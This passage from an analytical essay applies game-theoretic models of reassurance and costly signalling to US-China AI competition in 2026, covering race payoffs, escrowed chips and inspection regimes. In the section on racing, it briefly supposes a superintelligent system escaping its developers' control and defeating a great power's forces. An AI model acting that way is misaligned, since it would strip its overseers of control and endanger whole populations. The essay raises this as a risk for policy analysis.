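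To Russia, which was outside the arrangement, NATO enlargement looked like a hostile alliance moving closer. Kydd concluded that enlargement had damaged trust between NATO and Russia even as it built trust among the members. Scholars still argue over how much of the later hostility came from enlargement and how much from other grievances, such as Western air strikes that Russia opposed. Kydd's basic game has only two players, so it cannot represent a gesture that builds trust with some states while damaging it with another, even though most real gestures are seen by more than one state.

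### Students playing the game

Researchers can never be certain of a state's type from historical cases. The main advantage of a laboratory is that they assign the types themselves. Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. The computer paired the players at random for each game and gave each player a type. The second-round payoffs were those in the first table above, in dollars, so two security-seeking players who cooperated earned $1 each.

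Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was security-seeking, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After seeing their partner's first move, players guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and stated how confident they were. Then they played the second round.

Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favor the theory. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, Kydd's model predicts that two security-seeking players will always cooperate in the second round. If reassurance failed under these conditions, it would be unlikely to succeed anywhere else.

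The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. As the stakes rose, greedy players stopped cooperating in the first round sooner than security-seeking players did. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative openings at stakes of 0.2 but nearly 85 per cent at stakes of 2, and their partners became more willing to believe them. But high stakes also deterred security-seeking players from opening cooperatively, so pairs of them did best at middling stakes, where cooperative openings were both fairly common and fairly convincing. The same pattern appeared even when trust was high, where the model mostly predicts that both types will open by cooperating and players will learn nothing about each other's type.

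Cooperation was disappointingly low. With all levels of trust combined, security-seeking pairs cooperated most often at stakes of 0.6, and even then only just over 40 per cent of the time in the second round. Under high trust, cooperation peaked at 54 per cent, at stakes of 1. Under low trust, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, although the model predicts that they will always cooperate at 0.8 and 1.

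These figures understate how trusting individual players were, since one nervous player is enough to prevent mutual cooperation. If partners had decided independently, each would have needed to cooperate only about 73 per cent of the time for both to cooperate in 54 per cent of pairs. But governments also need two willing partners, so the figure for pairs is the relevant one.

Some players were too suspicious. Security-seeking players defected 43.4 per cent of the time when cooperating first would have earned them more, given how other students actually behaved. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, for example, opening with cooperation earned an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 for defection. These defectors also learned less from their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by an average of 0.189, compared with 0.254 for players who had cooperated themselves.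 They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes concluded that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do, but may describe how some people think.

Low trust did more damage than Kydd's optimistic conclusion suggests, though the narrower range of workable stakes would explain some of it. In preliminary trials that used only low trust, cooperation peaked at smaller stakes than the model predicted. If officials are as nervous as these students, a government should probably start with a smaller gesture than the model implies.

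The experiment leaves open whether real officials are as nervous as the students were. Yoder and Haynes point out that many of their subjects were economics majors at a highly ranked programme, who should have understood the incentives, and that play did not change much with practice. If experienced policymakers reason better than students, the model should predict their behaviour better than it predicted the students'. The difference in stakes is harder to dismiss. A student who trusted the wrong partner in the second round lost 33 cents. Real officials risk far more, which might make them think harder but might also make them assume the worst. But they can also talk to each other, gather intelligence and watch a rival for years, while the students had only a single move to go on.

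### Who believes a costly signal

The Purdue players agreed about what a cooperative opening cost because the payoffs were on the screen, but people judging a real concession may disagree about its cost. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) argue in *The Price of Peace* that standard theories treat a signal's cost as a property of the signal, when it also depends on who is reading it. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which Tehran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Costly signals mainly increased trust among the people who had needed reassurance least, and so drove opinions further apart.

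In Kydd's separating equilibrium, a concession can't widen the gap in trust between observers, because everyone ends up with the same belief. A small change in assumptions makes this possible. Suppose two observers see the same concession, one with trust of 0.6 and the other with 0.2, and both think a security-seeking state would certainly make it. If both also think a greedy state would make it 25 per cent of the time, their trust rises to 0.86 and 0.50, and the gap narrows slightly. But if the sceptic thinks a greedy state would make it 80 per cent of the time, perhaps as a trick or because sanctions have left it no choice, the sceptic's trust rises only to 0.24, and the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.62.

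Officials, not members of the public, negotiate arms treaties, and they have better information and stronger reasons to judge a rival correctly. Still, American officials disagreed about Gorbachev in much the same way. Reagan was persuaded by 1988, but Scowcroft still had doubts in January 1989. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a state trying to reassure a rival has to know something about the people it is trying to convince. A concession chosen to please a rival's doves may not reassure its hawks, and hawks are likely to be in charge of a wary government.

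## Reassurance in the AI competition between the United States and China

American and Chinese views of each other's AI programmes resemble British and German views of each other's fleets before 1914. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian (2025) calls the competition a security dilemma. Washington has tightened export controls and restricted technology transfers in the name of security, which China sees as an attempt to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony. Xiao thinks that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way out.

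### Two models of an AI race

Scholars who model an AI race disagree about what the two governments want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as does Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), in which two countries choose whether to pause or advance their AI programmes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Katzke and Futerman, treats it as a trust dilemma. The table gives their illustrative payoffs, for which only the order and the gaps within each column matter.

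| Outcome for the country | Gan | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2.5 | 10 |
| It advances, the rival holds back | 3.2 | 2 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival advances | 0.6 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the assumptions used to justify it. These are that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. If so, they argue, a rival would have reason to attack the leading project before it finished. The winner might also lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat a great power's armed forces. Even a controlled system could give the people running it enough power to end democracy at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*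 (2025), partly because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else.

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the trust threshold is only 1/9, so a government could risk holding back even if it thought its rival was probably greedy. But this assumes that holding back alone is only one point worse than a race. If superintelligence threatens a state's survival, being the only one without it might be far worse. The threshold rises to 0.58 if the payoff for holding back alone is −10, and to 0.90 if it is −71.

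Changing one of Gan's risk estimates makes the two models similar. Gan assumes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. If the first figure were 35 per cent, advancing alone would be worth 2.45 instead of 3.2, slightly less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma with a threshold of 0.92. At 40 per cent, the threshold would fall to 2/3. A government's type may therefore depend on how dangerous it thinks AI is, as well as on how much it wants to dominate.

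Both models assume that each government knows which kind of rival it faces, whereas Kydd treats this as uncertain. An American official can't be sure how dangerous Chinese leaders think a race would be, or whether they agree among themselves. Types are fixed in Kydd's game, but in the AI competition, convincing new evidence about the dangers of AI could turn a greedy government into a security-seeking one.

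### When the later prize is overwhelming

Reassurance is hardest when a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. An unconvinced rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining the advantage, even at some risk of nuclear escalation.

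They identify two difficulties. The power shift problem is that a country's present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once nobody could restrain it. A penalty that looks enormous today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. The type shift problem is that voters can replace officials, and that holding great power may change what officials want. Mearsheimer's worry about changing intentions is acute here because no official has ever held power on that scale.

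Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner had already applied the same scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), an early study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty |
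| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of building a base abroad |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The expense of maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party |

Sunk costs fail to reassure because a greedy state gains more from avoiding an early war than a security-seeking state does. Suppose that the United States would lose 3 in a preventive war, and that using a decisive strategic advantage would be worth 10 to a greedy United States and nothing to a security-seeking one. A security-seeking government would accept a sunk cost of up to 3 to avoid the war, but a greedy one would accept up to 13, because it would also gain 10 later by using its advantage. The greedy government would therefore match any sunk cost that a security-seeking one would accept. Installment costs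 fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can reassure a rival by making even a greedy government keep its promise. If the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 10, both types of government would make it and keep it, so the rival could relax without knowing which type it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them.

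With an escrow, the penalty for breaking a promise would be a material loss rather than damage to reputation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, knowing that it would lose them if it broke its promise. Chips suit this purpose because the United States would never need them back. With an ordinary deposit, a greedy state could wait for the refund and then attack. But the chips would have to be worth more than the advantage itself, and a country with that much power might seize them.

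Foreclosure guarantees would remove the option of attacking altogether. For example, American developers might build AI systems that could not design weapons for a disabling first strike, or that always refused to. To feel safe from such a strike, a rival would have to be certain that these limits held, that no secret system existed, that later systems would have the same limits, and that ordinary AI-assisted research had not produced the weapons anyway. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, so nobody could offer such a guarantee soon.

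Kydd's model implies a similar problem. Any present concession has a very small α compared with a prize this large, so a greedy state will imitate it. A larger concession will not necessarily help. Kydd's basic game assumes that both types value the rival's trust equally, but a decisive strategic advantage is worth more to a state that would use it. Suppose exploiting a trusting rival in the second round is worth 5 to a greedy state instead of 1. The greedy state will then refuse to imitate only if α is at least 14t, while a security-seeking state will still go first only if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t). No α meets both conditions unless t, the level of trust, is at least 3/7. Kydd's claim that some gesture can always separate the types therefore fails for very mistrustful states, which most need such a gesture.

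### Why rivals might still be reassured

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance under realistic conditions, in which a rival is uncertain whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would abuse that advantage. The United States then only needs to keep the rival's fear below the point where the rival would start a war.

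Suppose a rival thinks that being overpowered would be five times as bad as a preventive war, so it will attack if it puts the danger above 20 per cent. It sees a 70 per cent chance that an overpowering advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. Together these put the danger at about 29 per cent. If American signals reduced the chance of abuse to 40 per cent, the danger would fall just below 20 per cent, and the rival would not attack even though it would still be deeply suspicious.

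Modest measures might achieve that much. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, reducing the secrecy around weapons developed with AI, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Giving Congress more control would hinder a president who wanted to attack more than one who didn't, as Kydd's argument requires. Such measures could also backfire, because new rules for weapons developed with AI might suggest that the United States would soon have them.

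Reassurance may become harder as AI improves. If rivals become surer that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, American signals would have to be more convincing. It is also much easier to persuade a rival not to start a war than to persuade it to slow its own AI programme. A Chinese government that put the danger at 19 per cent would still have strong reason to keep racing.

### Talks and gestures in 2026

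The two governments have at least begun to talk regularly. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that officials had held a first dialogue within the existing trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, but the proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up an incident channel and hold the next round of talks in November, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

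Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the AI talks should cover next, still carried a note that the next round was set for November. It is unclear whether that round took place. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Each government can learn from what the other does, even if the other's recent acts were not meant as reassurance. Three questions help to show how much it can learn: Would a greedy state do the same thing? Could a security-seeking state do it without taking on too much risk? Can the rival check that it has happened?

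On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A greedy United States would do this, but a security-seeking one that feared China might do it too. Suppose a Chinese official sees a 40 per cent chance that the United States is security-seeking, and thinks that a greedy United States would impose the rule 95 per cent of the time and a security-seeking one 80 per cent of the time. The official's trust should then fall only to 36 per cent. In practice it may fall further, because officials who already see US policy as containment probably think a security-seeking United States would be less likely than that to impose the rule. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the curbs would test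 the détente.

The rule is at least easy to observe, and its removal would be too. Lifting it could be a costly signal, but it would carry a large risk for a security-seeking United States, because China could keep the benefits even if it turned out to be greedy. Letting China buy some chips, as Washington still does, is a smaller gesture. AsiaOne reported Bessent's remark that the best of these chips, Nvidia's second-tier H200, had attracted few Chinese orders. The sales are also weak evidence of American intentions, since a greedy United States might want the revenue and prefer China to depend on American suppliers.

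Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control at all times. A greedy state can make this promise as easily as a security-seeking one, because human commanders can start wars of conquest. Neither side can easily check how much a person contributed to a decision inside the other's command system. The agreement may still reduce the risk of an accidental war, which neither type of state wants. Xiao makes a similar case for the earlier understanding between Xi and Joe Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which showed that the two countries can agree on matters of survival despite their rivalry.

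The incident channel could prove more informative, depending on how the governments use it. Setting it up reveals little about a government's motives, because even a greedy government would want the information it could gain. Former officials cited by Chow say that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Reporting its own accidents would reveal more about a government, because each report exposes a weakness that a rival might exploit. The rival can sometimes check a report if the accident affects systems outside the country. A series of honest reports would be the kind of small first steps that Kydd recommends for mistrustful states, although a patient greedy state could report minor accidents and hide the important ones.

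Testing requirements would be a larger step. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Caixin commentary goes further and proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. A binding requirement would delay a country's own developers. If a greedy government cares more about winning than other governments do, the delay would hurt it more. But Washington has been reluctant to accept such delays. Trump said in September that he did not want to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

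### How far verification can replace trust

If neither government can prove what it wants, inspections might make each side's intentions matter less by limiting the harm a cheating rival can do. With the payoffs used earlier, a security-seeking state needs trust of at least 1/2 to cooperate. Suppose inspectors had a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat early enough for the state to defect too and receive 1/3 instead of nothing. The threshold would fall to 0.29. If trust were only 0.1, inspectors would have to succeed about 89 per cent of the time for the state to cooperate.

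Inspections can also deter cheating. In Gan's model, both countries pause work on more capable AI but continue safety research. A country that secretly advances gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. Complying is worth 2.5, so even a greedy country will comply if it expects to be caught at least 32 per cent of the time. Monitoring at that level would use up about 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating instead of racing.

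This standard is lower than it sounds, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The calculation also requires some knowledge of how much the rival wants to win. If the value of a successful breakout rose from 3.2 to more than about 3.9 and nothing else changed, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than cooperation was worth. A decisive strategic advantage might easily be worth that much, so the prospect of one threatens verification as well as costly signals.

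Deterrence also becomes harder over time, because Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months even during a pause. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster, and the agreement would end after 18.9 months because the necessary monitoring would cost too much. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the agreement to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate.

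The result also depends on what counts as winning. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart and still reach the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to launch a cyberattack or make a threat.

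Inspectors would also need to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train more capable models, so Katzke and Futerman seem optimistic in arguing that the distinction would be easy. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the rival's territory.

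Such inspections might expose military and commercial secrets, a risk that Gan's monitoring cost leaves out because it includes only resources. A government would therefore need some trust before it let inspectors in, so verification could not supply all the trust required. But the same risk could make admitting inspectors a costly signal, as it was for Gorbachev. The United States and China could begin with one data centre each, which would put fewer secrets at risk and let both countries test whether the inspections worked.
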